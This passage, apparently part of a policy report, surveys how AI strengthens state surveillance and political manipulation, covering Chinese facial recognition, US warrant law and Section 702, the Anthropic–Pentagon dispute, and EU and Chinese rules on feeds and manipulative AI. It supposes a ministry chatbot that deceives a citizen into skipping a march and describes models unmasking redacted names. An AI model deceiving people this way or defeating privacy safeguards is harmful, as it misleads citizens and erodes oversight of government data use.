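When an officer photographed a crowd in 1985, somebody had to recognise the faces. Facial recognition software can now do this. The best evidence on whether it reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja and colleagues combined records of almost three million Chinese government contracts with more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

The researchers first found that local governments bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest in their area. It is harder to establish whether these purchases reduced protest, because places that buy cameras differ from places that don't. The researchers therefore compared how protest responded to the weather, which affects how many people turn out but which local governments can't control. Weather that usually increases protest had a smaller effect in areas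 that had bought a lot of facial recognition.

This is good but indirect evidence that the technology deterred protest. Areas that bought cameras may also have hired more police or made more arrests, and the count of unrest depends on news reports, which a strict local government may suppress. The study also predates the wide use of LLMs. It still shows that a surveillance system can reduce protest without detecting what anyone thinks, since Irena only has to believe that the police could use the cameras to find her afterwards.

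Police may use AI to find a protester long after a protest. The Insider reports that Belarusian police have searched footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests with AI and jailed people years after they marched. In Turkey, the security services matched street footage with social media profiles during protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, and detained about 2,000 people. Russia is further behind. By May 2026, only about 7% of its 15 million cameras, or about a million, were connected to AI.

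States also use some of these systems to punish people. Iran enforces its rules on covering hair with cameras that can trigger a fine, a blocked bank account and a court summons without involving a police officer. Women continue to defy the rules, which suggests that automating punishment does not guarantee obedience.

An AI system's accuracy matters less when nobody can challenge its results. Early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people in Xinjiang, wrongly classed some as high risk, and Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow it without question. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a model that recommends whether to prosecute. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against its advice has to explain why and fill in a form for approval. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so defendants had little chance before AI arrived, but the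 form makes dropping a case more work than following the model's advice to prosecute. Amodei and Carlini worry that AI will replace officials who might refuse an order, whereas the Shanghai system keeps the officials and records each refusal.

### Self-censorship after Snowden

Surveillance can change what people do even when they have little reason to expect arrest. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's internet traffic the agency collected. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. After the revelations, views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how he measured the drop, and did not recover quickly. Views of less sensitive articles showed no similar fall.

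The Boston Marathon bombing that April had probably raised interest in terrorism, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Penney also counted page views, not people, and could not ask anyone why they stayed away. Still, reading an encyclopaedia is legal and rarely gets anyone into trouble. If news of surveillance deters people even from that, Irena has much stronger reasons to avoid looking up the march.

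Publicity caused the effect, since the agency had already been collecting the data for years without readers changing their behaviour. A state could exploit the same reaction by pretending to watch people more closely than it does.

### Which limits remain

AI helps a government most when it already controls the platforms and the police. AI does not provide that control and can threaten it. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that networks producing cheap, varied and apparently human text could endanger the party's rule. The ministry's own propagandists use the same tool.

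The table sets out six limits on earlier states and how far AI has changed each.

| Limit on past control | Effect of AI | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Removes most of it for reading and writing | People still handle doubtful cases, run front organisations and make arrests |
| Loyalty of staff | Weakens | Fewer clerks can refuse or leak, but engineers, police and foreign suppliers can |
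| Precision | Weakens | Models grasp context that keyword lists miss, but do worse in some minority languages and with rare plotters |
| Feedback | Weakens slightly | Private messages reveal more than public ones until people grow afraid, and subordinates still exaggerate |
| Monopoly of channels | Leaves | Law and ownership decide who controls a platform, and opponents can generate text too |
| Force | Leaves | A program can issue a fine, but soldiers still decide whether to fire on a crowd |

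## Legal limits on government surveillance with AI

Most surveillance law regulates how a government obtains information. Police need a judge's permission to open a letter or tap a phone, but once they lawfully hold the contents, they can usually read them as often as they like. People had some protection while governments lacked the staff to examine most of what they held, but governments can now use language models to examine it without breaking any rule.

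A law can limit how a government collects data, buys it, analyses it or acts on the result. American law strictly limits some kinds of collection but is much looser about everything else. Suppose Irena lived in Ohio and a federal agency wanted to know whether she had been at a march.

| How the agency finds out | What it needs |
|---|---|
| It demands her location history from her phone company or Google | A warrant from a judge |
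| It buys location data that her phone's apps have sold | Only the money, in the government's view |
| It finds a message she sent to a foreigner under surveillance | Yearly court approval of the whole programme, but no warrant for her |
| It asks a model to search data it already holds | Mostly compliance with internal rules |

### Demanding location data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which a judge grants if there is probable cause to believe a search will find evidence of a crime. For decades, courts held that people gave up this protection for records they shared with a company such as a bank or a telephone network.

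The Supreme Court departed from that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for seven days of location records from phone towers. It went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to reveal whose phones were in a certain area at a certain time. They asked Google for only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), but the Court ruled six to three that this was still a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

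A geofence search starts with a place instead of a suspect, much like the searches Schneier expects AI to make routine. The Court did not decide whether a warrant can cover everyone in an area. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, lower courts must now decide whether this warrant had probable cause and was specific enough. If they accept such warrants, police will need a judge's approval but could still search a whole crowd.

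The warrant rule best restrains police who want a conviction, because a judge can exclude evidence they obtained illegally. It is less effective against a government agency that only wants to know who was at a march, because if the agency never takes a marcher to court, a judge may never examine how it identified them.

### Buying the same data

Agencies can avoid the warrant rule by buying data. According to Just Security, they argue that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels a company to hand over records, but not when it buys them on the open market. This argument has some merit, since an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy the same data. But Kagan's reasoning that people do not surrender their privacy by using a phone normally seems to apply equally to data that an app sells. *Chatrie* did not settle the question, because it concerned data that police had demanded.

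The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. A 2024 policy calls for intelligence agencies to give extra protection to "sensitive" data they buy, but it doesn't specify that location data is sensitive. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of Americans' personal information.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a pending bill with sponsors in both parties, has a similar aim.

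A ban on agencies buying data would be fairly easy to enforce, because purchases leave contracts and invoices that auditors can check. An agency could get round it by paying a company for conclusions instead of data, such as a list of people who probably organised a march, unless Congress banned that too. A ban on future purchases would also let agencies keep the data they had already bought.

### Section 702 lapses, but the surveillance continues

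The government also obtains Americans' messages through foreign intelligence collection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allowed agencies to obtain the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. A special court approved the procedures once a year. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that conversation too, and the FBI can later search for the American's messages without a warrant.

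Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, partly because Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump picked a loyalist with a background in mortgage regulation to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). But orders issued under the law remain valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*), and the court reportedly approved the latest ones in March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies will generally need an order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

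Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan in a letter on 12 November, and by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal.

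The security case for the Section 702 programme is strong. According to Michigan Public, the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader, quotes a warning by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the programme would put troops at greater risk. Getting a separate order for every target would mean preparing almost 1,000 applications a day. Many would fail, because a foreigner can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power.

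These arguments support spying on foreigners more than they support warrantless searches of the collected data for information about Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the government's privacy watchdog, which found that agencies had not shown those searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. The surveillance court has also called the FBI's rule-breaking, which included searches for people arrested at protests, "persistent and widespread".

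The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant for searches aimed at Americans, except in emergencies. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) objects that the bill repackages proposals Congress rejected in 2024. A more substantial objection is that investigators often lack probable cause early on, when they are trying to learn whether an American in contact with a target is an accomplice or an intended victim. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that a genuine threat would usually provide probable cause. That may be true once investigators understand the threat, but it doesn't help them when they have only a vague suspicion.

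In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that searching the collected messages for information about an American is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment and requires a warrant. The judge compared it to searching a phone, which police may not do without a warrant even after lawfully seizing it. The surveillance court takes a different view. If the judge's view prevails, it would limit the government's use of AI to analyse data it already holds.

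### Searching without typing a name

The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94%. This suggests that rules on analysis can work, at least when officials have to record each search. Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law in 2024.

AI could make this count misleading. The rules apply when an analyst enters an identifier, such as a name or an email address. But according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, if an analyst asks a model who is organising a protest, it could name Irena even if nobody typed her name and she had never used the word "protest". The number of recorded searches could then fall while the agency examined more people. A warrant requirement that applied only when someone typed a name would have the same weakness, so Congress would need to make it cover any search likely to single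 out an American.

Models also weaken two other safeguards that Just Security describes:

- **Masking.** Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model may be able to work it out from the context, as models did with some redacted interviews, without leaving any request on file.
- **Deletion.** Agencies are supposed to delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official certifies in writing that they need it for foreign intelligence. A model could draft thousands of justifications, and the official might sign them with little thought.

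These problems are worse under Executive Order 12333, which allows agencies to collect communications abroad in bulk, with no court involved. The National Security Agency once recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. It could now use an AI model to read transcripts of calls like these.

Most of the proposed reforms protect only Americans. If Irena lives abroad, a US agency would still not need a warrant to search her messages. End-to-end encryption would protect her better, because a company cannot hand over messages it cannot decrypt. Unlike a legal rule, encryption does not depend on the agency's restraint. The company may still have to reveal account details, such as when she connected.

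### What American agencies already use

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company's terms allowed them to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence. The share of that intelligence that concerns Americans is secret.

More is known about immigration enforcement. Besides using FALCON-SA, the immigration agency ICE hired the software company Palantir in 2025 to build ImmigrationOS for about $30 million. The system helps ICE choose whom to deport and track each case. ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that tries to identify people from photographs of their faces. According to press reports in 2025, the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas so that it could cancel their visas. The government can cancel a visa without a criminal trial, so it may never have to prove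 in court that the AI classified a post correctly.

Local police are adopting AI too. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, senators from both parties said that Flock's AI camera network might violate constitutional privacy rights (News From The States, *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say*, 2026).

The main federal rules on AI for national security come from the president, who can change them without Congress. President Biden issued a memorandum and a set of safeguards in 2024, but agencies had wide discretion over when to apply them. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced both with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy law when they use AI, but gives no details. The administration was due to publish a fuller framework in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it has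 done so. Even a detailed framework would be weak protection against a president who wanted to misuse AI, because that president could withdraw it.

A statute would be harder to undo. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) proposes extending the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records on people, and adding independent oversight. Such oversight matters because people can't complain about a search they don't know happened.

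### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

A supplier can also limit surveillance through its contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

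On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

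Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court found no good reason to expect any, because Anthropic cannot alter a model, switch it off or see what officials ask it after delivering it to the Pentagon. The judge also found it hard to believe that the government feared sabotage, since it had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and was still discussing work on a newer model.

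In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), decided on 25 September by two votes to one, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that doing so did not violate the company's freedom of speech.

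This conflict arises partly because the laws differ. The law before the appeals court covers a risk from "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the courts also judged similar facts differently. The district court found that in one case where Claude refused requests, the government's public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic quickly worked to fix the problem. It also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the overseas operation.

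Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

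The Pentagon had found other suppliers by then. In May 2026 it announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

### Whether a supplier should limit lawful uses

The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, not Anthropic's unelected executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor controlling lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. Another concern is that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier to decide. The Pentagon's negotiator said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

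Anthropic argued that it knew its models' weaknesses and did not consider the models reliable enough for either use. It also said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer answers much of the complaint about a veto, because a company that helps its customer switch suppliers controls only its own product.

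The two sides disagree mainly about whether the law already gives enough protection. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said Anthropic's restriction on surveillance was unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. But as Just Security points out, the government does not count data it buys, or messages it picks up through foreign intelligence, as mass domestic surveillance. An agency could use a model to profile millions of Americans from purchased location records and still consider this lawful. If Congress closed that gap, a promise to use AI only lawfully would protect people much better, and suppliers would have less reason to add their own limits.

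A contract can restrict how a government analyses and uses data, where American law is weakest, but it would not stop a government that wanted to cheat. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak. A government can also switch to a less demanding supplier, as the Pentagon did. Restrictions trained into the model are harder to evade, but the appeals court counted them as evidence of a security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason to avoid them. The main benefit of Anthropic's refusal may have been that the public learned what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do.

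### The EU bans some uses outright

The European Union's AI Act places limits on what governments and companies do with AI, as well as on some data collection. Three of its bans, in force since February 2025, are especially relevant to surveillance:

- Nobody may use AI for social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did.
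- Nobody may build or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras.
- Police may not use live facial recognition or similar biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can ask within 24 hours.

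If Irena's ministry cut her housing benefit because a model had rated her disloyal, it would probably violate the ban on social scoring. The ban would apply whether the ministry had collected, bought or stolen the data, which is an advantage of regulating use. The ban on collecting facial images applies earlier, before there is a database for a later government to misuse.

The bans leave large gaps. They do not stop police from using a language model to read lawfully obtained messages. Police can also search recorded footage after a march, subject to the Act's less strict rules for high-risk systems. This may deter people from marching almost as much as live identification would.

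The largest gap in the EU AI Act is its exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wants to watch its opponents can call them a threat to national security and give the work to its intelligence service. Other EU law still offers some protection. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a government cannot escape EU privacy law by citing national security when it orders phone companies to hand over everybody's data, although people can challenge such an order only if they find out about it.

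In March 2025, Hungary's parliament openly defied the spirit of the EU's AI Act by passing a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Critics argued that this would violate the Act, since attending a banned march is a minor offence. No EU court had settled the question by June, when a huge crowd marched through Budapest. Police later said they would not fine the participants, probably at least as much because of the crowd's size as because of the Act.

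## Rules and defences against manipulative content and feeds

Laws against manipulation regulate communication, unlike a ban on facial recognition databases, which doesn't require lawmakers to decide what anyone may say. These laws must either separate unfair influence from ordinary argument or regulate something easier to define, such as the personal data used to tailor a message. Some defences work without a law, by helping people resist persuasion or letting outsiders check what a chatbot tells its users.

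### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Somebody supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
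3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. This means that they noticeably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The changed behaviour causes someone significant harm, or probably will.

A chatbot that learned deceptive tricks in training can break the rule even if nobody intended the manipulation, though it probably doesn't if the fault was incidental and its developer had taken proper precautions. The guidelines list messages tailored to a person's data as a possible form of manipulation. They also draw on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A chatbot that told Irena only true things about ambulances could therefore still mislead her in the legal sense.

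The ban requires significant harm, which probably excludes most political manipulation. Suppose the ministry's chatbot exaggerates how fast the ambulances are, and Irena stays home from Saturday's march as a result. The chatbot has deceived her and changed her decision. But the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the official text that explains the ban, describes harm mainly as serious damage to health or finances, and missing a march damages neither. A lawyer could argue that patients will suffer when the hospital closes, but would have to connect their suffering to Irena's decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm. A court might still interpret harm more broadly, since the guidelines include harm to society in some cases and call elections a sensitive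 context.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, so a ministry that breaks the ban may not be fined. The Act's national security exemption also applies to the ban.

It is too early to say whether the ban works, because authorities began enforcing it only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In March 2026, the official list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The European Commission turned down a suggestion to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging because they did not seem to meet the threshold for a ban (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU)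 2024/1689*, 2026).

The Act may do more through its rules for developers. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation, which could make their models harder to misuse before any ministry rents them.

The EU may soon protect consumers from manipulation better than it protects voters. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with nearly twenty new duties for businesses, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the proposal's prohibitions on manipulative design but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. If Parliament and the member states approve it, the act could cover a chatbot that steers shoppers towards sponsored products. Because it regulates only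 commercial practices, it would not cover a chatbot that steers people towards supporting a hospital closure.

### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) targets personalisation without requiring anyone to judge a feed's content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of the feed that is not based on users' profiles. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, explains in a complaint against YouTube that this option must be easy to reach from where people see the content.

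*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen a non-profiled feed to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued shortly before a national election, and on 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember each user's choice. Meta had said the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them for most Dutch users in about three. An appeals court upheld the order in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. For now, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), most Dutch users can choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow.

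The case shows that a small group can enforce the rule, but not that choosing an unprofiled feed protects anyone's opinions. In the feed experiments, people who left an algorithmic feed barely changed their views, while people new to X's algorithm changed theirs, so an unprofiled feed would probably help new users most. The DSA does not make that feed the default, and Fabbri asks whether people will use the option at all. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for researchers to find out how often users switch.

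EDPB (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection board, adds two conditions. Platforms should present the options equally, without nudging people towards profiling, and should stop collecting data to profile anyone who has chosen the feed without it. The second condition would also limit surveillance, because a platform that had stopped profiling Irena would have less data to hand over to the ministry.

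The rule does not prevent an owner from slanting a feed for everybody. The owner could rank posts by their popularity across the country, or bury every post about a march, without using a profile. A chronological feed offers better protection because the owner would have to delete or omit the organisers' posts to hide them, which the organisers could detect more easily.

### Political advertising

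The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers paid messages. Each advertisement must be labelled and show who paid for it. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. Profiling people by sensitive traits, such as health or political opinions, is illegal even with their consent.

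Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. This probably changed few people's opinions, since removing such advertisements from Americans' feeds in 2020 had no measurable effect. The consent rule may also do little to make messages less persuasive, because tailoring has added little in experiments. But the rule does make choosing whom to contact harder, and that choice seems to matter more than tailoring the message.

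The withdrawal may hurt weak campaigns more than strong ones. A new group that opposes a hospital closure has few followers and can no longer pay to reach people on the largest platforms, whereas a ministry already has followers and regular press coverage. The regulation also exempts official information from public authorities unless they design it to influence a vote or the making of laws and regulations. Irena's ministry would surely describe its note about ambulances as public information.

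### China's rules for recommendation algorithms

China gave users a right to switch off personalised recommendations in March 2022, more than a year before the DSA's equivalent rule applied to the largest platforms. Its regulation also lets users delete the labels a company has attached to them, and prohibits algorithms that encourage addiction or charge people unfairly different prices. On paper, these protections are at least as broad as the European ones.

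The same regulation that demands "mainstream values" also requires companies to display approved content prominently on home pages, in trending lists and in pop-up notices. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the internet regulator. A user in China who turns off personalised recommendations therefore still sees content chosen by the state. Irena, for example, would still see the official story about the hospital at the top of the page.

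The two systems also differ in who can enforce the rules. Bits of Freedom took a company to an independent court during an election campaign because it thought the feed was harming public debate. A Chinese group could hardly bring such a case against the promotion of official values, because the regulation requires that promotion.

### What the First Amendment rules out

American law protects speech from the government, and that includes a platform's decisions about what to show. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove posts or push them down the feed, because politicians there believed the companies suppressed conservative views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company expresses itself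 when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. She added that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinions.

This would make an American law requiring politically neutral feeds very hard to defend. The Court left open how far the protection extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no editorial standards. That could matter a great deal, because feeds mostly work by predicting clicks and replies. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of a Californian law that restricts personalised feeds for children, so some limits on profiling may survive. Courts also tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as who paid for an advertisement, more readily than limits on what a company may publish.

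The First Amendment would protect Irena if a ministry ordered a platform to bury the organisers' posts, but not if the platform's owner buried them because he agreed with the ministry.

### Why warnings may work better than labels

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a short warning helps people resist a persuasive chatbot. The warning explained that language models can sound confident while presenting only one side of an issue, and that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to a model that tried to change their minds.

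The first experiment, with 1,992 people, used GPT-4.1 to argue about housing. The second, with 1,216 people, used Grok 4.5 on 15 political questions. Across both experiments, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (likely range 36.8% to 59.5%). The effect was about 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, where the result was less certain.

The warning may have reduced the chatbot's effect by more than half. The models mostly argued against people's existing views, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them. Some of the measured change may therefore have been this drift, which a warning cannot prevent.

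Labelling AI-written content has worked much less well. In a study published in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

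These results can both be right, because a label identifies who wrote a message while a warning gives people a reason to doubt it. People who learn that a machine wrote an argument may assume that the machine is neutral, especially if the label calls it an expert. Orchinik and Rand base their explanation on earlier research which found that people resist persuasion more when they recognise the attempt. The experiments also differed in format, and people can challenge a chatbot but not a leaflet. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test both the label and the warning on the same messages and conversations.

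This is a problem for the EU's new disclosure rules. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to AI, which is closer to the label that failed than to the warning that worked. The rules also require a label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, with a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. An official could read the note to Irena, approve it and send it without a label.

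Warnings also have limits. Participants read them just before the conversation, but people who see the same notice every day might stop noticing it. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and an advance notice did not stop most participants from choosing a sponsored product. A warning might also make people resist accurate information, such as a chatbot's correction of a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

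A warning that also disclosed which side the AI would argue for worked no better than a general warning. This is useful because a school or newspaper could give the general warning without knowing who controls a particular chatbot.

### Letting users choose the algorithm

Users who switch off profiling still get whatever feed the platform offers instead. Some researchers want to go further by letting people choose among algorithms from many suppliers, an arrangement known as middleware. A user could pick a feed run by her union, a newspaper or a group of doctors, and no single owner would decide what the whole country saw. The social network Bluesky already lets users install feeds that other people have built.

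Letting users choose an alternative feed would target the platform owner's control over what they see. Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's X feeds without the company's help, which is good evidence that this is technically possible. There is much less evidence that it would protect people. Many users never change their settings. Those who do may choose a feed that agrees with them, and a partisan group could offer one that is more slanted than the original. Whoever runs the alternative feed may also learn what its users read, and a government could then demand that data from them as well as from the platform.

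Smaller controls would be easier to introduce. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* found in 2024 that Meta and TikTok mostly let users filter out particular words or hashtags, and questioned how useful a completely unpersonalised feed is. A user who wants recipes from strangers but political posts only from friends has to give up one of them. More people would probably use a separate setting for each kind of content, though nobody has shown that it would reduce manipulation.

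### Checking chatbots and their training data

Audits look for slant that users cannot see. Comparing a chatbot's answers in different languages, or its refusals on questions about different governments, has already revealed clear differences, but this method can miss a slant that is the same everywhere.

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that Waight and colleagues worry that a chatbot separates "information and opinion from their source", so that a government's claim looks neutral. Waight and colleagues want developers to examine their training data more carefully in every language. EU law now helps a little by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains that supplied the most text. A summary may miss official articles that other websites have copied, and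 removing all official articles would leave a model without information about what the government says. It might be better for the chatbot to name its sources, so that users could see when an answer came from a government.

The DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to audit their feeds, and since October 2025 these researchers have had a formal procedure for obtaining non-public data. Such audits could reveal a slant that no individual user would notice, but only if the platform provides complete data and researchers know what to ask for.

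### Comparing AI with citizens' deliberation

An audit can show that a chatbot favours one side, but that side may have better arguments. DeliberationBench addresses this problem by comparing a chatbot's influence on people's opinions with that of deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, each with between 393 and 962 participants, on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots. They found a match between the chatbots' influence and the polls' that was unlikely to be due to chance, and no such match among people who had chatted about travel instead.

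The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others. They rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, for example, but it influenced them about as much. So a company cannot judge from users' satisfaction whether a model has an unusual influence on their politics.

The test could serve as an alarm for a chatbot like the ministry's. If citizens who had heard both sides moved against the closure while the chatbot's users moved towards it, somebody should find out why. Hewitt and colleagues consider a difference especially worrying if it benefits the company that made the model. They do not want developers to train models to match the polls, because a model can reach the same result by worse means and may sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

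The method also depends on who runs the poll. Experts choose the briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that some bias is unavoidable. The ministry could hold its own poll with its own briefings and announce that the chatbot had passed. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Averages can also hide personalised manipulation. If a chatbot pushed half its users one way and half the other, the average might not move, so an auditor would have to examine separate groups as well.

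### When the regulator is the danger

Anyone with the power to stop manipulation also has some power over speech. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets a government minister order people to publish corrections. The first orders, issued within a few months, went to opposition politicians and a critic of the government. Recipients can appeal to a court, and some of what they wrote may have been false. But a minister has a political interest in which claims are corrected.

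Measures differ greatly in how much they would help a government that wanted to abuse them.

| Measure | How Irena's ministry could abuse it |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative content | Call the organisers' posts manipulative and remove them |
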